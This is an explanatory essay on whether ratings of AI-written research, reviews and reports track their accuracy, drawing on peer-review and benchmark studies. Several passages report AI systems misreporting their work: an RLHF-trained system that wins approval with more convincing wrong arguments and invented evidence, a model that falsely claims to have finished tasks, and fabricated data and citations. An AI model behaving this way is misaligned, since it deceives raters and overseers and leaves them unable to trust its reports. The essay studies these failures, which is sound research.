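A rater needs a few seconds to read a claim but perhaps five minutes to check it. The researchers who rated AI safety proposals for TASTE had about six minutes per proposal, which left hardly any time to open a cited paper. If lack of time were the main problem, reviewers with unlimited time should find most errors.

Medical journals have planted errors in manuscripts to test whether reviewers notice them. For a 1998 study in *JAMA*, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted and added eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and 221 responded. On average, a reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses.

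Blinding may make reviewing fairer, but in this study it didn't make reviewers better at finding errors. Reviewers who didn't know who had written the paper found no more weaknesses than those who did, and were less likely to recommend rejection.

Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger study with 607 reviewers for the same journal. Each reviewer got three papers, one after another, with nine major and five minor errors planted in each. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

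These reviewers had days or weeks and could have found the errors from the manuscript alone, so a shortage of time can't be the whole explanation. It may still contribute, because busy, unpaid reviewers often spend only a few hours on a manuscript. Neither study tested this directly, which would require giving different reviewers different time limits.

The evaluators studied by Oliveira and colleagues relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, which fits the idea that people take shortcuts when checking takes more work. But the scoring form also changed each round, so it may have caused some of the increase.

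Raters are likely to miss errors outside their own expertise. A report on school start times might combine sleep medicine, education statistics and the cost of running buses, and few people know all three. Schroter's reviewers most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, an error that medical reviewers learn to look for. They were worse at noticing problems with how the study fitted into earlier research, which they could judge only if they knew that research.

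Knowing the field doesn't prevent every mistake, though. Huang and colleagues' specialists were working in their own fields, and some of their mistakes probably concerned details that even a specialist has to look up.

Even so, it helps to choose raters with different backgrounds. Suppose each of three raters has an independent 20% chance of recognising a false claim. The chance that at least one of them recognises it is

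1 − 0.8³ = 0.49.

If the three raters have the same training and would all recognise the same errors, the chance stays at 20%. A panel of similar experts can therefore agree closely and still miss many of the same errors.

### Training on human approval

Training can also lead an AI system to make errors that raters miss. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a system's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgements, and the developer trains the system to give answers with higher predicted ratings. If people tend to approve of confident mistakes, RLHF can unintentionally make those mistakes more common.

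Choosing the best-rated of many drafts has a similar effect. In the earlier model, where a score is the sum of accuracy, fluency and noise, if a draft scores 5 points above average, then on average 3 of those points come from fluency and only 1 from accuracy.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small AI systems before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the systems chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for their choice. In the other, they wrote short computer programs. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. They did not tell the raters which version of a system had produced each output.

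The raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program. They could consult the passage or run the program, and they earned more for correct judgements. The following table shows how often they approved wrong outputs, counting only problems that the system got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training signal | Change in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
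|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general user preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests per program | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the system's answers were correct. When the system was trained on ratings of similar arguments, raters misjudged 58.5% of its answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

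The raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained version of the model. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds compared with 540). The time limit probably made them easier to mislead, but it was the same for both versions, so it can't explain why their judgments were worse for the trained one.

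The change in the arguments is especially relevant to ratings of consistency. Before training, the system sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, a useful warning sign that was easy to notice. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing.

### A dispute over the training experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the system had learned to answer questions about passages that were cut off after a few hundred words. By their estimate, the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check the answer against the text.

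Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two question-answering setups, this time giving both models the full passages. They also used a newer AI system and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had been close to 50% after the original training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, so access to the facts made a large difference. They didn't repeat the study with human raters or retrain the programming system.

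Wen's team defends the setup in a reply published as part of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real people can't check long sources in a short time. The original paper, however, mentions neither choice and presents the training as standard practice.

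The original study still shows that training can produce wrong answers that people are more likely to approve, since real people made those judgements. But it is weak evidence that ordinary training usually does this. Together, the two results suggest that training on approval is most dangerous when the approval comes from a person or model without access to the facts. A rater who scores a report without opening its sources is in much the same position as that reward model.

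### AI reviewers and fabricated papers

Researchers increasingly use AI systems as raters too. These systems don't get tired and have read about more subjects than any one person, which might help them catch errors. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI raters on papers about AI research that GPT-5 had written without running any experiments, so all the results were invented.

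The reviewers were o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, all released by OpenAI in 2025. The researchers first had them score 200 real submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, to find out what score corresponded to acceptance. They set one threshold at an average score of 7, which brought the reviewers' acceptance rate closest to the conference's rate of about 32%, and another at 6.667, where a paper had at least an even chance of being accepted by people.

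The study compared six sets of fabricated papers, which differed in the persuasion methods they used. Depending on the set, the reviewers accepted 32% to 67% of the papers at the stricter threshold and 49% to 82% at the looser one. Even the least successful set was accepted about as often as real submissions.

The three AI reviewers flagged problems, but not often enough. Depending on the set, at least one of them flagged integrity concerns in 31% to 52% of the papers. Most of these concerns came from o3, while GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each flagged fewer than one paper in ten.

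Even when an AI reviewer raised a concern, it often still gave the paper a score high enough for acceptance. This happened with 26% to 52% of the papers that o3 flagged and at least half of those that o4-mini flagged, though o4-mini flagged very few. A reviewer can therefore miss an error, or notice it and still not lower the score. Noticing errors seems to have affected the decisions of Schroter's human reviewers more. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper had spotted the biased assignment of patients, compared with under 40% of those who didn't reject it.

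Jiang and colleagues then asked the AI reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication while reviewing a mixture of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers with at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. Asking for a check didn't make the scoring stricter, though some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved, since the reported totals don't separate real papers from fabricated ones.

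No people took part, so these results don't show how human experts would have scored the papers. Newer AI systems may do better. The reviewers had only the text and could not search the literature or run code, but many human raters also work from the text alone. The judges in *ReportLogic* that gave credit for padding had a milder version of the same weakness.

### How training could concentrate hidden errors

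Bowkis and colleagues argue that this problem could grow as AI systems do more research. They are concerned with research on whether advanced AI systems are safe, but most of the reasoning applies to any research that people judge by reading. It has five steps:

1. Some research tasks have no clear criteria for a good answer, and human judgement of them is wrong in systematic ways.
2. Developers train AI systems on human judgements of these tasks.
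3. Training makes approved outputs more common, so it removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss.
4. The remaining errors are therefore mostly of the kinds that reviewers are least likely to notice.
5. Approval from those same reviewers is then poor evidence that the work is correct.

The first step is plausible for broad judgements but not for every claim. For example, the school report's figure of 0.3 grade points is much easier to check than how far an experiment on one AI system supports a conclusion about a more capable one. Bowkis and colleagues give a historical example of mistaken judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon the idea.

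The second step only partly describes current practice, since developers also train systems on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The argument therefore depends on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks without clear answers. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone can rely on this, because people lack the judgement needed to measure success on the harder tasks.

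The third and fourth steps are easier to assess with numbers. Suppose an untrained system makes 10 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and training removes errors in the same proportions. The result is:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total | Errors reviewers miss | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 20 | 11 | 55% |
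| After training | 2 | 9 | 11 | 8.5 | 77% |

The remaining errors are much harder to find, as the argument implies. But reviewers now miss 8.5 errors instead of 11, so the work that passes review is more accurate. Concentrating errors where reviewers don't look isn't enough to make that work less accurate.

That would require another change, such as training that creates new subtle errors because they help an output win approval. If subtle errors rose from 10 to 15 while obvious ones fell to 2, reviewers would miss about 14. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues looks more like this case, because approval rose while correctness barely changed. Readers who rarely catch a system's mistakes might also come to trust it more and stop checking.

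Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why AI errors may be hard to find. AI systems can make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Systems with the same training may also repeat one mistaken assumption across many papers, and papers that appear to support each other could then all be wrong for the same reason.

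This is an argument about what could happen, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. It cites failures of recent systems, including that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible programming tasks in 29% of attempts. Running the program exposes such a claim fairly easily, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are easy to catch. They expect errors to become harder to catch as people give AI systems tasks that are harder to verify.

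### Whether better raters would catch the errors

Most of the raters in these studies worked under poor conditions for finding errors. Hosking's raters were online workers, Wen's had a few minutes, and the journal reviewers were not warned about the planted errors. Raters with proper training, enough time, access to the sources and instructions to look for errors might do much better, and their high ratings would then be more trustworthy.

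The question-answering task supports this reply. A passage of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but the raters had three minutes. Groups of three to five people with no time limit answered the questions well enough for their answers to serve as the key, so the raters' failure reflects their conditions as much as the limits of human judgement.

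Specific instructions can help too. Experts who deliberately searched AI-written research proposals for plagiarism found copying that an ordinary quality score wouldn't reveal. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study became much more accurate when AI systems gave them evidence to assess. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected group of trained raters who have an incentive to be accurate.

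Training alone has helped less. In a 2004 study by Schroter's team, reviewers who had just attended a workshop or used a self-teaching package found about three of nine major errors, compared with about two for untrained reviewers. That is a large relative improvement, but the trained reviewers still missed about two thirds of the errors. A short course also doesn't give reviewers a day to check the sources.

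Bowkis and colleagues list better selection and training of judges, clearer interfaces and structured discussion as ways to improve human judgement. They think these are likely to be insufficient because human judgement is fundamentally limited, but they don't test this claim. The claim is weak for errors that a person can confirm by opening a source. It is stronger for broad judgements about what a body of evidence implies, where extra time may only make people more confident in a shared mistake.

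Telling raters to look for errors can also make them flag sound work. When Jiang and colleagues asked o3 only to detect fabrication, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones. Its overall accuracy was 57%, barely better than guessing. The journal studies couldn't have revealed this problem in people, because every manuscript contained planted errors. A fair test of raters would include both sound and flawed texts, and count false alarms as well as errors found.

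## Studies that compare ratings with later checks

To learn whether well-rated texts are accurate, researchers have to rate and check the same texts, or at least texts from the same kind of source. Few studies do both. Some of them look for copied ideas, some test whether an idea works, and some compare statements with their sources. Only comparing statements with sources finds factual errors directly, because a copied proposal can still describe its method accurately, and an idea can fail in practice even if the proposal contains no false statements.

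### Ideas that experts rated as novel

The best-known study of AI research ideas is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024). They asked 49 natural language processing researchers to each write up a project idea, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. An AI model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing their source. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but the difference could have been due to chance.

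The AI ideas went through much more selection than the human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) explain in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* that the system generated 4,000 ideas per topic and kept about 200 after removing near-duplicates. It then compared the remaining proposals in pairs, over five rounds, to find the strongest. Each person submitted one idea. The study therefore measures what the whole system can produce, and a typical idea from the same AI model would probably have scored lower.

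Reviewers can judge novelty only against the work they know. If a proposal renames an existing method, a reviewer who hasn't read the original paper may rate the proposal as novel.

Gupta and Pruthi tested for this by instead telling 13 experts to presume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si's system, four proposals that Si's team had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system. For the new proposals, each expert named a topic they knew well and chose three of five proposals on it. The experts scored similarity to earlier work from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers.

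The experts gave scores of 4 or 5 to 18 of the 50 documents (36%). Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of the 18 cases (24% of all documents). They could not reach the authors in the other six cases. The confirmed cases were two of the four examples from Si's team, three of the ten papers by The AI Scientist, and seven of the 36 new proposals.

One of the published examples proposed a way to measure how uncertain an AI model is about its answers. Its method matched the one in an earlier paper part by part but used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for what the earlier paper called a weighted adjacency matrix. Other experts later found the match, which the reviewers in Si's study had not noticed when they rated the text blind.

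The experts might have exaggerated similarities because they had been told to expect plagiarism. In four cases, the earlier papers' authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more, and the 24% figure takes those corrections into account. A bigger limitation is that nobody searched for the sources of the human proposals in the same way. Perhaps a quarter of the human proposals would also resemble earlier papers. If so, the AI ideas could still be more novel on average, as the reviewers thought, even though many were not novel at all.

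Software was a poor substitute for the suspicious experts. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether AI models could detect the copying. When a model received both the proposal and the original paper, it detected the copying about 89% of the time. When it had to find the original with a search tool, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals it checked. The main difficulty is finding the original paper, and an ordinary reviewer has no reason to look for it.

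These are failures of originality. Borrowing a method makes a proposal factually wrong only if the proposal also claims that the method is new. Its other claims may all be accurate.

### The same ideas after people carried them out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested ideas from the first study in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea; 24 of the ideas came from AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

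Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost the lead they had as proposals, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

This design is stronger than most because the researchers could compare scores for the same idea before and after the experiments. Humans also wrote all the final papers, so reviewers couldn't have recognised or favoured AI prose.

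The second measurement is still a rating, though the reviewers could now see results. With only 43 projects, a few unlucky ones could change the averages. Some of the AI ideas' larger drop in ratings may also come from chance in the first round, since a lead that is partly luck tends to shrink when measured again.

The fall in novelty scores suggests that they depend on more than the originality of the idea, because running an experiment can't make an idea less original. Reviewers may have been judging the novelty of the finished paper instead of the idea. Or weak results may have lowered their opinion of everything else, which would be a halo effect.

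The study shows that reviewers who rated the proposals overestimated how well the AI ideas would work relative to the human ones. This doesn't show that the AI proposals contained more false statements, because a claim such as "This method should reduce errors" is a forecast, which can be reasonable when made and still turn out wrong.

### Consulting reports with right and wrong answers

Ratings and checks agreed much more closely in a benchmark of business research. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave three AI systems 70 management consulting tasks. Each task came with two to four files, which often contained deliberate traps such as inconsistent units or a footnote that contradicted the main text.

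Former consultants scored each of the 210 responses from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, precision in carrying out the task, and format. A second expert reviewed every set of scores. Each response also went through an average of 15 yes-or-no checks written for that task, such as whether a figure was right. An AI model then read the experts' written comments and tagged the failures they described.

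| System | Mean expert score (0 to 3) | Checks passed | Responses tagged for fabricated data | Responses tagged for invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 deep research | 1.89 | 60.2% | 17 of 70 | 11 of 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research | 1.68 | 58.2% | 16 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | 1.55 | 48.6% | 48 of 70 | 7 of 70 |

The three systems ranked in the same order on the expert scores and on the checks. Across the 210 responses, the rank correlation between expert scores and check results was 0.80. Claude had the lowest expert score and by far the most responses with fabricated data, so the experts did not reward it for fabrication.

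Invented citations are the exception, because o3 had the best ratings but also the most responses tagged for them. The counts, 11 and 5, are small, and a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five if the two systems were equally prone to this failure. The tags are also rough. Asthana and colleagues found that the AI model's tags overlapped with those from a simple keyword search only about a third of the time.

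The ratings agreed with the checks partly because the rubric had experts score some of the same things. Data integrity covers whether facts and citations are accurate, and a precise execution requires correct calculations. Ratings of only the four qualities in this report might have agreed with the checks less well.

Scores for data integrity correlated at 0.74 with scores for precision but only 0.45 with scores for format, the lowest correlation between any two criteria. Someone who judged Claude and Gemini by format alone would have called them about equal, since they averaged 1.74 and 1.67. For data integrity, however, Claude averaged only 1.23, well below Gemini's 1.63.

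In one task about delivery riders in India, Claude cited a data sheet for an electronic component and two programming questions from Stack Overflow. All three pages exist, but none is related to delivery riders.

The benchmark is weaker evidence for individual scores than for the overall pattern. One expert scored each response and a second only confirmed or corrected the result, so the benchmark doesn't show how closely two independent experts would have agreed. Parts of the paper's text also contradict its tables by reversing the order of the systems.

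### Accuracy and presentation in DRACO

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, scores accuracy and presentation separately. It contains 100 tasks adapted from real requests to the company's research tool. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, helped write about 39 criteria per task. Roughly half of each task's criteria concern facts, and about six concern presentation, such as clear formatting and an objective tone. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, decided whether each report met each criterion.

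| System | Factual accuracy | Presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity deep research (with Opus 4.6) | 67.9% | 90.3% |
| Perplexity deep research (with Opus 4.5) | 62.9% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | 57.9% | 73.8% |
| Gemini deep research | 54.9% | 87.1% |
| OpenAI o3 deep research | 51.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 46.7% | 65.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini deep research | 39.7% | 58.1% |

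The seven systems rank similarly on presentation and accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Presentation scores are a decent guide to which of two systems is more accurate, but they sometimes mislead. For example, Gemini beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 13 points on presentation but trailed it by 3 points on accuracy.

All seven systems scored 12 to 32 points higher on presentation than on accuracy. The presentation criteria may be easier to meet, so this gap alone does not show that the systems write better than they check facts.

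Accuracy in *DRACO* also has an unusual meaning. The score measures how many of the important facts a report gets right, rather than its error rate. Nearly all of the factual criteria name something that a report must state correctly, and on average fewer than one per task penalises a false statement. A report that leaves out a required figure therefore loses accuracy points, while one that adds a false figure that the criteria don't cover usually doesn't.

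Experts did not rate these reports either. The benchmark shows that a report's scores on two properties can differ when the same AI judge assigns both, and human raters might separate the two properties more or less well. Perplexity's own product ranked first, which is a reason for caution, although the company made the test harder for its product by sending back any task on which it scored above 90%. Two other AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked the top four systems in the same order.

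### Polished writing and publication

Comparing a few systems can't show whether good writing is a useful sign of good research in general. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Keigo Kusumegi, Yian Yin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examined about two million preprints, papers that researchers post online before journal review. The researchers used statistical traces in the text to estimate which authors had written with AI help. They then measured how complex each paper's writing was and whether the paper later appeared in a journal.

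More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among papers with them. Editors once had some basis for treating sophisticated prose as a rough sign of careful work, but doing so now would mislead them about papers written with AI.

*Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (WashU, 2026) reports that the editors of the management journal *Organization Science* ran an AI detector on 6,957 submissions from a five-year period that began two years before ChatGPT's release. Since that release, submissions have risen 42% and writing quality has fallen. Manuscripts with very little detectable AI text were the most likely to be published in any journal. More than 30% of the journal's reviews now contain some AI writing, and those reviews are harder to read and discuss data less.

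People who submit AI-written papers to a journal may differ from people whose work ends up in an experiment, which may explain why writing quality dropped even though readers in the experiments preferred AI prose. WashU links the surge in submissions to the pressure on academics to publish, and that pressure probably leads to some hurried papers.

Neither study checked any facts. Journals reject some accurate papers for being dull and publish some papers with errors, so publication is only a rough sign of quality. AI detectors also make mistakes, and some reviewers may have marked a paper down because it sounded like AI. The preprint study does show that a feature of the writing can stop predicting how reviewers judge the research once a machine can easily produce that feature.

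### AI peer reviews with fewer mistakes

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that blind preferences and accuracy can agree. The study used reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on colleagues' drafts before journal submission. These reviews are probably better than ordinary journal reviews. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality high or very high.

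The study covers 124 papers and 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers under two conditions. In one, it received the manuscript and the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers, but had no tools. In the other, it had a prompt written for AI and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

GPT-5.5, an AI model from a different company, compared the human and AI reviews. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* reports that three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair, and the editors preferred it 87% of the time. The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas that the study scored, including methods, theory and the use of sources.

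If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% is 26 of 30 judgments. The 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 95%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the editors judged the same few papers. Even the bottom of that interval is well above half, so the editors' preference for the AI reviews is probably real. The AI judge's perfect record is weaker evidence because AI models sometimes favour text by other AI models.

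To test whether the judge mainly preferred AI prose, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. If so, the rewritten reviews should have done about as well as the AI reviews. They report that the AI reviews still did better in every analysis, although rewriting can also change a review's content.

They also checked the claims in the reviews against the manuscripts. Incorrect claims were about a third as common in the AI reviews as in the human reviews, and the AI reviews contained no fabricated sources. So the reviews that judges preferred were also more accurate, at least about what the manuscripts contained.

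A lower error rate doesn't always mean fewer errors. If a human review makes 20 claims and 6% are wrong, while an AI review makes 60 claims and 2% are wrong, each contains 1.2 errors on average. The AI review gives the paper's author many more correct claims, but just as many wrong ones to deal with.

In *The Machine Starts*, a post in his newsletter, the political scientist Paul Musgrave objects to the comparison because the judges did not have the original papers. He argues that they were therefore choosing between forms of review, not between scholarly judgments. That goes a bit too far, because an experienced editor can tell a specific criticism from a vague one without the paper. But an editor couldn't tell from the review alone whether the criticism was true, so the study's evidence about accuracy comes from its separate check of the claims.

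The version of 28 October includes a style test designed to check whether judges preferred form or substance, so Musgrave's further complaint that the study has no such test is wrong about that version. His point about the rubric is better. A scoring guide with seven areas rewards a reviewer for covering everything, while a good human reviewer may concentrate on the two problems that decide whether the paper works. RapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive, so the rubric suits the service, but it may suit a journal editor less.

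King and Worthington had no obvious reason to want this result. King, who directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, told Times Higher Education that they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing. Nobody had peer-reviewed the paper when the article appeared, and the study did not measure whether the AI comments led to better papers.

### Why another study of peer review found more AI errors

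In Kim and colleagues' study of reviews for *Nature* journals, the AI reviewer built on GPT-5.2 was wrong or unclear nearly twice as often as the best human. When whole reviews were compared, however, the GPT-5.2 review matched or beat the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers, according to the project's website, CMU Paper Reviewer.

The studies differ in ways that could explain this. King and Worthington used a newer AI model. Kim and colleagues also set a higher standard by comparing AI with whichever human reviewer had done best on each paper, while King and Worthington mostly rated a single reviewer per paper.

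The two checks also tested different things. Anyone can compare the claim "The authors never report the size of the control group" with the manuscript, but it takes an expert to judge whether "A larger control group would change the conclusion" is right. Kim and colleagues' scientists had to judge criticisms of both kinds. An AI reviewer could be very good at describing what a paper contains but only fairly good at identifying what is wrong with it.

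Results from other journals are mixed too. King and Worthington mention a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also mention a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal in which two blinded editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

Even where the preferred group is also the more accurate group, the better-rated texts within each group may not be the more accurate ones. Consider these six invented reviews:

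| Review | Rating out of 10 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI review 1 | 9 | 3 |
| AI review 2 | 8 | 2 |
| AI review 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Human review 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Human review 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Human review 3 | 4 | 4 |

The AI reviews have higher ratings (8 against 5 on average) and fewer errors (2 against 5). Yet within each group, the review with the highest rating has the most errors. An editor who picks the highest-rated AI review would get the least accurate of the three. Testing for this pattern requires each review's rating and error count, not just the group averages.

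### Consent forms that scored higher and invented more

*Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports both ratings and later checks of the same texts, collected by doctors at a Beijing hospital. The texts were parts of consent forms for patients about to start a powerful treatment for conditions such as arthritis. Consent forms are not research, but they have to describe a particular patient correctly, and they can be checked against that patient's records. Most research reports have no comparable record to check against.

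For each of 70 patients, the study compared a text by the treating doctor with one that DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote from the patient's records. The researchers put all 140 texts in the same format and removed signs of their source. After two hours of training, three rheumatologists who had written none of the texts scored each one on 13 items. They had the patients' records, so unlike most raters, they could check the facts.

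Two other doctors separately traced each clinical statement back to the records, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Measure | AI texts | Doctors' texts |
|---|---|---|
| Median total quality score | 60 | 50 |
| Median fidelity score from the raters | 4 | 4 |
| Texts with invented or unsupported information | 19 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Texts with inaccurate information | 7 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Texts with important omissions | 6 of 70 | 14 of 70 |

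The AI texts scored much higher but were much more likely to contain unsupported information. Typically, the AI stated as fact something medically plausible about the patient that the records didn't support. The differences in inaccuracies and omissions could have been due to chance.

The total score hides this because fidelity was only one of its 13 items. A text whose fidelity score fell from 5 to 1 would lose four points, less than half of the AI texts' average lead of 9.95. Of that lead, 9.38 points came from the sections on benefits, risks and alternative treatments. The doctors had often written very little about alternatives, where their median score was 1 and the AI's was 5.

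At first sight, the raters also missed the problem when they scored fidelity itself. They gave the AI texts 0.11 points less on average, and this difference was no longer statistically significant after Xie and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. But a single fidelity score has to cover every kind of error, and the doctors' texts had more omissions. Suppose a perfect rater takes off one point for each of the three kinds of error that a text contains. The AI texts would lose

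(19 + 7 + 6) / 70 = 0.46 points

on average, and the doctors' texts would lose

(0 + 5 + 14) / 70 = 0.27 points.

The expected gap is therefore only 0.19 points, which is within the study's uncertainty range of 0.02 to 0.20. The raters may have noticed many of the errors, but readers can't tell from the scores. A text could get a fidelity score of 4 for inventing a symptom or for leaving out an old diagnosis, though these errors can have very different consequences for a patient.

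The comparison is limited because it comes from one hospital and used a new rating scale. The AI also received instructions that covered the same sections as the scale, while the doctors wrote their forms during ordinary clinical work. The doctors might have written more about alternatives if they had known that raters would score their forms. That would have reduced the AI's lead in quality, but the 19 AI texts would still have contained unsupported statements.

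### Agreement and disagreement across the studies

In the table below, "agreed" means the texts or systems with better ratings also did better on the check. The third column separates factual errors from problems with originality, effectiveness or publication.

| Study | What people or AI judges rated | What the check measured | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si's first study, with Gupta and Pruthi | Novelty of AI research ideas | Originality: copying from earlier papers | Not for some ideas; 12 of 50 AI documents had confirmed borrowing, but nobody checked human ideas the same way |
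| Si's follow-up | Proposals for AI and human ideas | Effectiveness: new ratings after people carried out the ideas | No; the AI ideas lost their lead |
| Asthana and colleagues | Consulting reports, on five criteria | Facts and calculations: yes-or-no checks for each task | Mostly; the order of systems was the same, except on invented citations |
| *DRACO* | Presentation of research reports, by an AI judge | Facts: whether the report stated the required ones correctly | Mostly; the rankings were similar, but Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 changed places |
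| Kusumegi and colleagues | Complexity of the writing, measured by software | Publication in a journal | Yes for papers without signs of AI; the reverse for papers with them |
| King and Worthington | AI and human peer reviews | Facts: claims compared with the manuscript | Yes; the preferred AI reviews had about a third of the error rate |
| Kim and colleagues | Significance of correct criticisms in peer reviews | Correctness of all criticisms, judged by scientists | No; the AI criticisms were more significant but more often wrong |
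| Xie and colleagues | Quality of consent forms | Facts: statements traced to patient records | No for unsupported information; no clear difference for other errors |
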